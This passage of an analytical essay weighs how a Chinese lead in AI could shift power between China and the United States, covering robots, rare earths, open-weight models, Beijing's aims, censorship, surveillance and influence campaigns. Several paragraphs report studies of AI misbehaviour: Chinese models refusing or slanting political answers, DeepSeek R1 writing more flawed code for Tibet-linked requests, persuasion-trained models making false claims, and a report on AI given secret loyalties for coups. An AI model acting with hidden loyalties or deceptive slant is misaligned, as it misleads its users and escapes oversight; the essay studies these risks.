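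The United States recovered from losing in Vietnam, but the winner was a small country that could not take America's place. If the United States lost to China over Taiwan, it would be losing to its main rival. The fall of Singapore to Japan in 1942 is a closer comparison. Britain regained Singapore in 1945 after Japan's defeat, which was mainly the work of Britain's allies, but it never recovered its old authority in Asia.

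## How a Chinese lead would reduce American power

A Chinese lead in AI could reduce American power without a battle, through trade, technology and the choices of other governments. When Britain lost Singapore in ten weeks, its economy had already been smaller than America's for about seventy years. Some of the American losses would require AGI. Others have already begun, although China is still behind in AI.

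### Five mechanisms and their limits

*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's paper for CNAS, proposes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. Stokes expects all of them to have limits.

The most obvious gain in power would come from faster growth and greater productive capacity, as long as AGI was cheaper than the alternatives. A government with influence over the world's information could shape what foreigners read and believe, but only through products they chose to use. New military capabilities would add power only once they had been procured and produced, and only if they worked against an opponent who was adapting.

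Large-scale misalignment or loss of control would weaken everyone, including the country that built the AI. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), a news agency's account of Stokes's report, describes this as an area of common interest for Washington and Beijing.

The political effects of advanced AI could also hurt the leading country first. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warns that Beijing's push for intelligent robots carries risks for the labour market that could jeopardise economic growth. If China led in AI and put tens of millions of its factory workers out of work, its government might be too busy dealing with the consequences to displace America abroad.

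Stokes starts from AGI and asks what it would change. Starting instead from the components of American hegemony, such as industry, the dollar and alliances, makes it easier to see which of them a Chinese lead could affect.

### Factories, robots and electricity

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). American factories installed nearly 38,500 and Japanese factories 36,219, according to InfoCom's report on the same survey, *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). Chinese installations rose by 20% in a year. China already had about 2 million factory robots at work, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*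 (2026).

These totals partly reflect the size of China's workforce. The Robot Report ranks the United States eighth in the world for robots per 10,000 factory workers, ahead of China, which has 166. At that density, China's 2 million robots imply about 120 million factory workers, compared with roughly 13 million in the United States. Both countries therefore installed about three new robots per thousand factory workers in 2025, so American factories are automating about as fast as Chinese ones, though the United States has far fewer factories.

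For national power, total industrial output matters more than the number of robots per worker. China's shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, while American yards build about 0.1%. In a long war over Taiwan, China could replace lost ships much faster than the United States, even if American yards had more robots per welder.

It is less clear how much AI would add to this advantage. MERICS points out that most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do one task, such as sorting or assembly, and better AI does little to improve such machines. Humanoid robots could make more use of AI, but Chinese ones still lack dexterity, and their cost would have to fall by at least half before they made commercial sense. China still has an advantage in developing them, because its electric car companies already buy the batteries and sensors that robots need. Brookings'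 *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* likewise puts China ahead in physical AI and the United States ahead in software and AI agents.

Stokes reports that some researchers see robots as another route to general AI. Robots that handle real objects might help developers build "world models", AI systems that predict how physical things behave. If that worked, China's factories could help it gain a lead in AI as well as benefit from it.

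In RAND's simulations, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If China got the full gain and America got none, China's economy would double relative to America's in about 19 years. But American companies are adopting agents too, so the growth gap would probably be smaller unless China had AI that America could not match.

Electricity is another Chinese strength. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, says it builds more new capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Much of the new capacity is solar, which produces only a small part of its rated output over a year. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips, and spare power can't make up for that. If China solved its chip problem, however, it could probably connect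 new data centres faster than America.

The main obstacle to this channel may be a lack of customers. China's trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025 because its factories make far more than its people buy. AI that made those factories more productive would leave China with even more to sell abroad, and other governments could respond with tariffs, as the European Union did with Chinese electric cars. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* acknowledges that Chinese industrial policy builds real productive capacity, but finds linked weaknesses in both countries' AI strategies.

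### Chinese models and data centres abroad

Developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models into more than 180,000 new ones, according to The Cipher Brief. That is better evidence of adoption than Qwen's 700 million downloads, because adapting a model takes work, while one company's servers can download the same model thousands of times. Singapore's national AI programme, which had built its models for South-East Asian languages on American ones, released a version built on Qwen in November 2025. The Chinese company MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad.

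In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri attributes the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models to their being free and customisable, which the best American models are not. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's market share was highest in China and in countries such as Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, where American AI is hard to get. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. So some of China's gains are in markets that American companies cannot enter or have neglected.

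China gains customers as programmers abroad get used to its free AI models. A programmer in Nairobi who learns on Qwen may later rent computing power from Alibaba, which is why Alibaba gives the model away, according to The Cipher Brief. American labs lose revenue, and the US government loses some of its power to deny AI to governments it dislikes.

But free models give Beijing little power over the people who use them. Once the programmer has downloaded the weights, nobody in Beijing can switch them off, and she can replace them with an American or French model if a better one comes along.

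Data centres create a more lasting dependence. The Digital Silk Road is China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad. DFRLab (2026), a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes it as a central channel for China's AI cooperation and charts how countries become more locked in as they adopt more Chinese technology. If a ministry stores its records in a Huawei cloud, trains its staff on Huawei's tools and writes its software for Huawei's chips, leaving would mean moving the records, retraining the staff and rewriting the software. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin thinks this trap could be far more consequential than the debts some countries took on to pay for Chinese roads and ports. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, also named Chinese dominance of the whole AI "stack", from chips to applications, as a major concern on a Carnegie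 Endowment podcast.

So far, America has most of this kind of leverage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud computing. Huawei has too few chips to compete with them.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed design that lets one company's products work with another's. When a country's companies write the standard, they can collect patent fees and start with products that already comply. Huawei owns many of the patents behind 5G, so it gets paid even for some phones sold in countries that ban its network equipment. But it reported only about $560 million in patent revenue for 2022, less than 1% of its total revenue.

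Beijing has tried to go further. In 2019 Huawei and its partners proposed a redesign of the internet's basic rules at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Western governments and engineers objected that the redesign would give states more control over their citizens, and the proposal failed. Beijing has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Cronin calls the centre of its AI diplomacy.

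Most of the standards that matter in AI are informal and currently largely American. DeepSeek designed its service to accept requests in OpenAI's format so customers could switch without rewriting their software. Chinese companies also use a method Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to other programs. If Chinese models were the best, programmers would probably start copying Chinese formats instead. JPMorganChase thinks the growing market share of Chinese open models is already partly about setting standards.

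Setting a shared format brings less power than it might seem to, because customers can switch more easily between companies that use it. DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's format helped it take customers from OpenAI, and adopting a format designed in Hangzhou would help an American company win them back.

### The dollar

American sanctions do so much damage because the dollar is so widely held and traded. It makes up about 57% of the world's official currency reserves, compared with about 2% for the renminbi. In April 2025 it was on one side of 89% of currency trades, compared with less than 9% for the renminbi.

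A Chinese lead in AI could weaken the dollar's position in two ways. China could sell its AI services in renminbi, which would give foreign companies a reason to hold the currency. Foreigners might also sell American shares, of which they own more than $15 trillion, if they decided that the profits from AI would go to Chinese companies. One small test of this came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The shares recovered within months, and the dollar kept its role throughout.

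A fall in the dollar's value would make Americans poorer, but it would not make the renminbi a substitute. Central banks hold reserves in currencies they can sell quickly and move out of the country in a crisis. Beijing limits how much money can leave China, partly because Chinese savers might send a lot of it abroad if they could. Having the best AI would not remove this obstacle, because the Communist Party would still have to give up a control it values. Russia moved most of its trade with China out of dollars after 2022 because of American sanctions, not because of AI.

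### Alliances

The best evidence that a lead in AI can win over a foreign partner is how the United States won over the Emirati company G42. G42 wanted American chips and models, but American officials distrusted its ties to China. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. If China had the better technology, it could ask companies like G42 to remove their American equipment.

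Rich countries have used technology this way before. Drexel recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power. It made the United States look generous and pushed the Soviet Union into building reactors abroad at great expense. If China led in AI, it could make a similar offer of AI doctors and engineers, and the United States would have to respond with less capable ones.

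*AI Sovereignty* compares a country without its own AI to an air force that flies foreign aircraft and always depends on its supplier. The comparison suggests why an American ally might hesitate to rely on either Beijing or Washington for anything important.

Countries change military allies less readily than they change software suppliers. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal. Australia found other buyers for much of what it had been selling to China, and the following year it agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. An ally that feels threatened by China might therefore move closer to the United States as China gets stronger, as long as it still believes America can protect it. Losing a war over Taiwan would weaken that belief much more than China building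 better chatbots would.

Allies also matter because America is not big enough on its own. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no single Western market can match China's combination of a protected home market and vast production, so the West can keep its edge only by pooling demand and factories. If that is right, losing any large ally would also make American industry less competitive. China would benefit if these countries simply stopped coordinating with Washington, even if they signed no treaties with Beijing.

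### What the rare-earth restrictions achieved

In 2025 Beijing showed how much power a country can get from controlling the supply of one group of materials. Rare earths are metals used in small amounts to make strong magnets for car motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It then issued the licences slowly. By May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and Ford had to stop production at its Chicago car factory for a week.

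America imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, but Beijing could threaten industries worth thousands of times as much because they had no other supplier ready.

It is hard to say what Washington conceded because of rare earths, since the two governments were fighting over many things at once. Both cut their tariffs in May. When Beijing was still slow to issue the licences, Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet engine parts, and lifted those restrictions after Beijing agreed to speed up. In July, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the deal on magnets.

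In October Beijing announced much wider controls, covering five more metals and some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month, both sides backed down for a year. China suspended the new controls, and Washington halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The April licensing system stayed in place.

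JPMorganChase concludes that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it depends on Chinese minerals, and that this has exposed the limits of a strategy based on denying China technology. The H20 decision supports this. Beijing used its control of the minerals industry to get more of the chips it needed for AI, even though it did not have the best AI. But this leverage did not get Washington to give up its defence of Taiwan or offer China Nvidia's best chips.

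Buyers also started to look elsewhere. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a price nearly twice the market rate. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium, one of the restricted metals, in Malaysia. These projects will take years to replace Chinese supplies, and MP's large new magnet factory is not due to start until 2028. Japan, which had a similar scare in 2010, spent more than a decade reducing its dependence and still buys most of its rare earths from China.

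### Whether Beijing could cut off AI the same way

American AI companies have already tried something close to this. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from using its models. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered those developers discounts and help switching to their own models, and six months later DeepSeek released R1. The cut-off inconvenienced Chinese developers but gave Washington no visible influence over Beijing.

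If China led by only a few months, a Chinese cut-off would probably go the same way. An American bank that lost its Chinese model would switch to an American one about as good as the model it had used a few months earlier. It would have to retest its software and might lose some business to foreign competitors, but it would keep operating. Ford had no similar fallback for magnets, because it couldn't reuse the previous year's supply.

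The danger grows if the alternative supplier has gone out of business. Cheap Chinese rare earths helped to bankrupt the previous owner of MP Materials' mine in 2015, and America had far less to fall back on ten years later. Free Chinese models could bankrupt American laboratories too. Washington could keep them in business with subsidies and defence contracts, as it is now doing with MP Materials, though a frontier laboratory costs far more to support than a mine.

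AGI could also make the gap between the best model and the next best too wide to bridge. Suppose Chinese AI designed drugs, ran power grids and managed factories around the world, and American AI could not do these jobs. If China cut off access, a country that had reorganised its hospitals around the Chinese system and let its own specialists retire would be worse off than if it had never bought the system. This would give Beijing more leverage than it ever got from rare earths. It could even cut off one ministry or company at a time, as long as the AI ran in Chinese data centres.

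Even then, Beijing could not use the threat very often, because each cut-off would lead other customers to keep a second supplier, as the 2025 restrictions led car companies to look for magnets outside China. For the next few years, Beijing is likely to get more leverage from the physical goods that AI depends on, including minerals, batteries and electrical equipment, than from AI models.

### How Britain lost first place

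The passing of primacy from Britain to the United States took about eighty years.

| Kind of leadership | When the United States caught up |
|---|---|
| Size of the economy | Early 1870s |
| Output per person | Between about 1900 and 1910 |
| Navy | Equal by treaty in 1922, larger during the Second World War |
| Currency | Briefly in the 1920s, for good in the 1950s |

The shift from the pound to the dollar took longest. Economic historians have found that the dollar passed the pound in the world's reserves in the mid-1920s and fell back after 1931. Catherine Schenk, who has studied the pound's decline, dates the final shift to about ten years after the Second World War. By then, the American economy was several times the size of the British one. Many countries still held pounds because Britain owed them money from the war and limited how fast they could spend it.

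Between 1870 and 1913 the American economy grew about two percentage points a year faster than the British one. A gap of 3 points in China's favour would shift economic weight somewhat faster, and a gap of 10 points several times as fast. Other kinds of leadership, such as naval and financial, might not shift correspondingly faster. Two world wars forced Britain to sell its foreign investments and borrow heavily from America. Without the wars, Britain might have kept its naval and financial position for longer.

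Britain still has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and its own nuclear weapons, and London handles more of the world's currency trading than any other city. British people were much richer in 1960 than in 1900. But Britain lost its empire, most of its bases in Asia and, as it learned at Suez, the freedom to fight a war that its main creditor opposed.

The comparison with Britain's decline is misleading mainly because Britain gave way to a country it trusted. In the years before 1914, Britain reduced its naval forces in the Caribbean and left the region to the United States, because it did not expect the Americans to attack. It could save money by withdrawing in favor of a country that shared its language and most of its political ideas, and that later fought on its side in both world wars. The United States does not trust China in this way, so it would probably resist each loss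 of influence. That could make the change slower than Britain's decline, or much more violent.

America could also expect less help afterwards than Britain received. The United States lent Britain money in 1946, protected it through NATO and helped it build nuclear submarines. China would have little reason to do any of this for America. But the United States is much better able to look after itself than Britain was. It has a continent's worth of land and resources and about 340 million people, and it does not depend on an empire for its size.

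### Which channels have the most evidence behind them

The channels rank as follows, from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Channel | Already under way without AGI | What would probably need AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and manufacturing | China's lead in factories, robots, electricity and minerals | A growth gap wide enough to leave America far behind |
| Models and data centres abroad | Wide use of Chinese open-weight models | A dependence that customers could not escape |
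| Alliances | Partners trading alignment for technology, so far mostly with America | Allies leaving because America could no longer protect them |
| Technical standards | Chinese patents and proposals, with mixed success | Little |
| The dollar | Small shifts caused by sanctions | A Chinese economy so large that others accepted its controls on money |

Manufacturing comes first because China has already used it to extract concessions. Chinese models such as Qwen are clearly spreading, but nobody has yet shown that their use by a country's programmers changed its government's foreign policy. Alliances come next because G42 shows that AI can be used to win alignment, though G42 is a company in a country with no defence treaty with Washington, and a treaty ally would give up much more by switching sides.

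The evidence is strongest for China's hold on rare earths and its shipbuilding capacity, where a lead in AI matters least. China built both long before it had good AI models, and it would keep both if its AI laboratories fell two years behind.

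## What Beijing would do with a lead, and the effect on freedoms

Beijing could have withheld rare earths from American factories years before 2025, but it waited until Washington raised tariffs. How it would use a lead in AI also depends on its goals, and scholars who have read thousands of Chinese documents disagree about those goals.

### Two readings of China's aims

Rush Doshi, a political scientist who later helped make the Biden administration's China policy, thinks Beijing has been trying to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) relies on memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior Chinese officials, which he collected from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping websites. No single document sets out a master plan, so Doshi reconstructs one from the set phrases the Communist Party uses to state its agreed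 positions.

In his account, a leading power controls other countries by threatening them, rewarding them, and persuading them that it has a right to lead. From 1989, China quietly tried to weaken American control over China. From 2008 it built its own control over its neighbours, and since about 2016 it has been doing both around the world. If it succeeded by 2049, the Party's target date for "national rejuvenation", American troops might leave Japan and Korea, Beijing would control Taiwan, and China would have "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world.

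David Kang, who reviewed Ding's book, thinks China's aims are much more limited. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) used a computer to search 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping for three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is a status quo power that cares most about its own stability, borders and trade. Almost everything it claims, including Taiwan, goes back at least to the Qing dynasty of the nineteenth century. They say these claims did not grow between 2000 and 2023, although the economy grew from $1.2 trillion to $17 trillion.

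The obvious objection is that governments lie. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, points out that the data show "what China says it wants". Kang and his co-authors answer that Beijing teaches the same lines to primary school children, so these are at least the beliefs it wants its own people to hold. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a sympathetic commentary, adds that a government suffers politically if it contradicts what it has told 1.4 billion people. But a reader of that commentary notes that earlier empires rarely announced that they wanted to dominate anyone. Imperial Japan talked about a "co-prosperity sphere". If Chinese newspapers would read much the same whether or not Beijing wanted hegemony, 12,000 articles from them are weak evidence of what it wants.

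In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out another weakness of counting words. Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name misses many of the attacks. It would have missed the Chinese security official's complaint about "certain nations" and their advantages in AI.

Doshi's sources are better in this respect because officials writing for other officials have less reason to sound peaceful. But anyone who searches a huge archive for a strategy has a lot of freedom in choosing which sentences count, more than Kang's method allows.

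China's past actions offer a little evidence of what it would do with a lead. In September 2015 Xi said, standing beside President Obama, that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had put missiles on several of them. This is a good reason to distrust Beijing's reassurances, but it isn't evidence either way about China's ambitions beyond Asia.

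On both readings, Beijing wants Taiwan. A war there is the most damaging use China could make of a modest lead, so "limited" aims are less comforting to Americans than they sound. The readings differ on whether Beijing would go on to push the United States out of the rest of Asia and take over writing the world's rules.

### How a lead might change those aims

Doshi thinks Beijing changes strategy when its view of American power changes, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis and again after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump. He wrote before anyone was worried about a Chinese lead in AI, but his theory implies that China would become bolder if it gained a lead it expected to last. The theory is based on only a few such turning points, and China was also getting much richer throughout.

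If Kang and his co-authors are right that China's aims stayed the same while its output grew fourteenfold, a lead in AI might not change them either. But one letter replying to them argues that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its willingness to take risks has risen with its capabilities, as clashes with its neighbours show. This seems the better guide to what Beijing would do with a lead, because a government can become more dangerous without new goals if its old ones become easier to pursue.

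A country's goals can also grow. The United States had the world's largest economy by the 1870s but showed little interest in ruling Asians until 1898, when it defeated Spain and kept the Philippines.

For now, Xi offers to share AI. In July 2026 he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members all come from the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told DW, the German broadcaster, that China is "certainly not" pursuing AI dominance but will take the leadership that America gives up. Doshi could reply that a rising power builds its own order by rewarding other countries and winning legitimacy. China is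 also making these offers while it is behind, so they are weak evidence of how it would behave with a lead.

### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Jacob Stokes of CNAS considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, he writes, but it is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley and might never be.

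Official plans support this. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on putting AI to use. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 goes slightly further, with a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document and reads "explore" as a hedge. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which makes the commitment even weaker. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that much of the plan's other AI content repeats AI Plus almost word for word. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that AGI got less than half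 a sentence in 140 pages and suspects that the planners don't understand what AGI would mean.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology for the whole economy and are not aiming for AGI.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees. It describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres and pays for research, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products. On this view, the plans can leave AGI largely unmentioned because the companies state the goal publicly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through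 Self-Improvement*, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that his laboratory is betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound.

These are real ambitions, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that competes more on efficiency, adoption and robots. The industry isn't very confident of taking the lead, either. In January 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories met in Beijing at the AGI-Next conference. Liu reported in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent" and thought even 20% was optimistic.

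Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence than any of these statements. When Washington allowed the sale of H200s, Beijing held up the purchases to protect its own chip industry. If it had expected AGI within two or three years, and thought AGI would determine who ran the world, it would probably have bought every chip it could get.

If China takes the lead, a company will probably get there first and the state will then react. Graylin says that before January 2025 neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved. But he also says Beijing can direct its companies whenever it thinks an important national interest is at stake, and AGI would surely count as one. The fact that Beijing is not racing now is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with AGI once a Chinese company had it.

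### Pressure on American companies

Even on Kang's reading, the Party worries a great deal about its own stability, which gives it a reason to care what people say about it, including in the United States.

In January 2018 the hotel company Marriott sent customers a survey that listed Tibet as a country. A Tibetan group praised the company on Twitter, and Roy Jones, who earned $14 an hour at a Marriott customer service centre in Omaha, used the company's account to "like" the post. Chinese authorities had Marriott shut its Chinese website for a week. Marriott apologised to China and fired Jones.

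The National Basketball Association resisted Chinese pressure better. After the general manager of the Houston Rockets posted in support of Hong Kong's protesters in October 2019, Chinese state television stopped showing the league's games for a year. The league's commissioner put the losses at up to $400 million. The manager deleted his post but kept his job.

In 2020 Zoom, an American video-call company with many engineers in China, closed the accounts of activists in the United States after Beijing complained about their online meetings to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom restored the accounts when the activists went public. American prosecutors later charged a Zoom employee in China with disrupting such meetings on behalf of the Chinese authorities.

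In these cases, Beijing had leverage only over companies with customers or staff in China. A lead in AI would also give it leverage over companies that buy from China, which could eventually include almost any American business. There is no well-known case yet of Beijing withholding AI to silence an American. The closest example is in video generation, where Graylin thinks two Chinese models are already well ahead of their American rivals. Journalists who tried an early version of one of them, Kling, in 2024 found that it would not make videos about the Tiananmen protests or democracy in China. A film studio that wants such a scene can still use an American model or shoot it conventionally. It would be more vulnerable to pressure from Beijing if every competitor made films at a tenth of the cost with Chinese AI and no other model came close.

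### Political slant in Chinese models

Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the Party's line, and tests show that they do. For a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

CAISI looked for falsehoods as well as refusals. In September 2025 it asked three DeepSeek models and four American ones politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese, and checked whether the answers repeated Party claims that it considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated about four times as many as the American ones. An obvious limitation is that CAISI, an American government agency, decided which claims were misleading and looked only for Chinese ones. The Commerce Secretary also used the results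 to warn against using foreign AI. Still, the result points in the same direction as Pan and Xu's.

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. So for now, the slant affects the roughly 3.5 million people in the United States who speak Chinese at home much more than it affects other US residents.

Political training can also affect work that isn't political. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write many short programs. About 19% had serious security flaws when the request mentioned nothing sensitive, but the figure rose to 27% when the program was for an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone intended this. It may be a side effect of training the model to associate certain words with trouble.

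Americans don't always know that they are using a Chinese model. The American company Cursor had to admit that it built its coding model, Composer 2, on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how low prices and published weights bring Chinese models more users. Few people ask a coding assistant about Tiananmen Square, but developers also build tutoring programs and search tools on Chinese models.

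When a model's weights are open, people can retrain it to remove the slant. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that Beijing censors, and released the result for free. Such retraining would be impossible if Chinese laboratories took the lead and stopped publishing their best models, as some have begun to do. Americans who used those models would then send their questions to Chinese servers, and Beijing could have an answer changed overnight. They could still check the answers against American newspapers and somewhat worse American models. The danger is greatest when users don't check, as when a twelve-year-old asks a homework program about the Korean War and the answer leaves out how the war began.

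### Surveillance and harassment of critics

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts by governments against exiles between 2014 and 2024. China was responsible for 272, more than any other country. The count leaves out threats and online harassment, which are far more common.

In July 2023 the police in Hong Kong offered HK$1 million (about $128,000) each for help in arresting eight activists who had moved abroad. One of them, Anna Kwok, lives in Washington. In 2025 the police charged her father with handling her money. They also offered a reward for Joey Siu, an American citizen. In 2024 a man admitted that he had helped run an unofficial Chinese police station in Manhattan's Chinatown.

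This sort of repression takes a lot of labour, because someone has to read what exiles write, find out who they are and contact their relatives. AI can do much of that. In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales pitches for a tool to monitor Western social media for protests against China. The users said the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. A year later OpenAI described the notes of another user, who apparently worked in Chinese law enforcement. The notes were about an operation in which people posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States.

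Chinese officials did all this without a lead in AI. The monitoring tool seems to have run on a model from Meta, and both groups relied on ChatGPT. A lead might mainly change who finds out. OpenAI could read the conversations, close the accounts and tell the public. If the best models were Chinese, the police would use those, and no American company would see what they were doing.

### Influence campaigns

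In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese influence campaign that it traced across more than 50 websites and apps. The campaign was one of the largest found until then, but hardly any real people read its posts. Many of its pages' followers seem to have come from companies that sell fake followers.

AI could make these campaigns less clumsy. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had collected profiles of 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The documents describe a system that tailors messages to individual people and adapts to their replies. The researchers found signs of its use in Hong Kong and Taiwan but not in the United States, and GoLaxy denied their account.

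Beijing probably wouldn't need the world's best model to change people's political views. In a 2025 study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk about politics with 19 models. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to give plenty of facts and evidence, changed more minds than making it bigger. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims. A small open-weight model with the right training may therefore be enough.

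Beijing's harder problem is getting Americans to talk to its AI. A popular Chinese assistant would solve that, since tens of millions of people would start the conversations themselves. Slant in the assistant's answers would then amount to an influence campaign, and a lead would matter because it made the assistant popular.

### Countries that buy Chinese surveillance systems

Chinese AI already directly threatens the freedom of people in many other countries. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, compared with 32 that used it from American ones. The same year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police break into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, and that the police then arrested him and dozens of his supporters. Huawei denied the report.

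Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition technology from China, most of all in years of unrest. They did not see this pattern in purchases from the United States. The purchases from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the data can't show whether the technology caused the decline or whether governments that were already becoming more repressive bought it.

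A lead in advanced AI could give Beijing a way to read every message and listen to every call, which cameras can't do. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI with that ability would let a government watch its people as closely with a few hundred staff.

None of this takes away the rights of people in the United States, but it may affect American diplomacy if more governments come to depend on Beijing to stay in power.

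### Losing freedoms in order to win

The American government could use the same technology on Americans. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger liberal democracy even if the United States won. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, it would also let whoever controls it dominate Congress, the courts and the voters.

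A 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen. Like Aschenbrenner, they point out that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. 190 lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. The report warns about AI that is openly loyal to a head of government, AI with secret loyalties built in by a few insiders, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

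A race makes each of these more likely because it gives a government reasons to merge competing laboratories into one project, to keep the project secret, and to treat people who ask for oversight as helping Beijing. Less extreme versions have already happened. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, arguing that American companies had to be free of burdensome regulation to win. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The Pentagon said that mass surveillance was illegal and that it had no interest in it. But the law has not always stopped officials from misusing surveillance data. In 2023 a court disclosed that FBI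 staff had improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times, including searches for protesters and political donors.

Rivalry has sometimes made Americans freer, though. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because racial discrimination was helping Soviet propaganda. But rivalry with the Soviet Union also led to loyalty investigations of millions of federal employees. Competition with China could push American politics toward more freedom or less.

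### Whether a Chinese lead would concentrate power more

Many people who worry about concentrated power still prefer an American lead because the United States has elections, independent courts, fifty state governments and companies that sue the Pentagon. Power is already much more concentrated in China, which has a single party and a leader with no fixed term.

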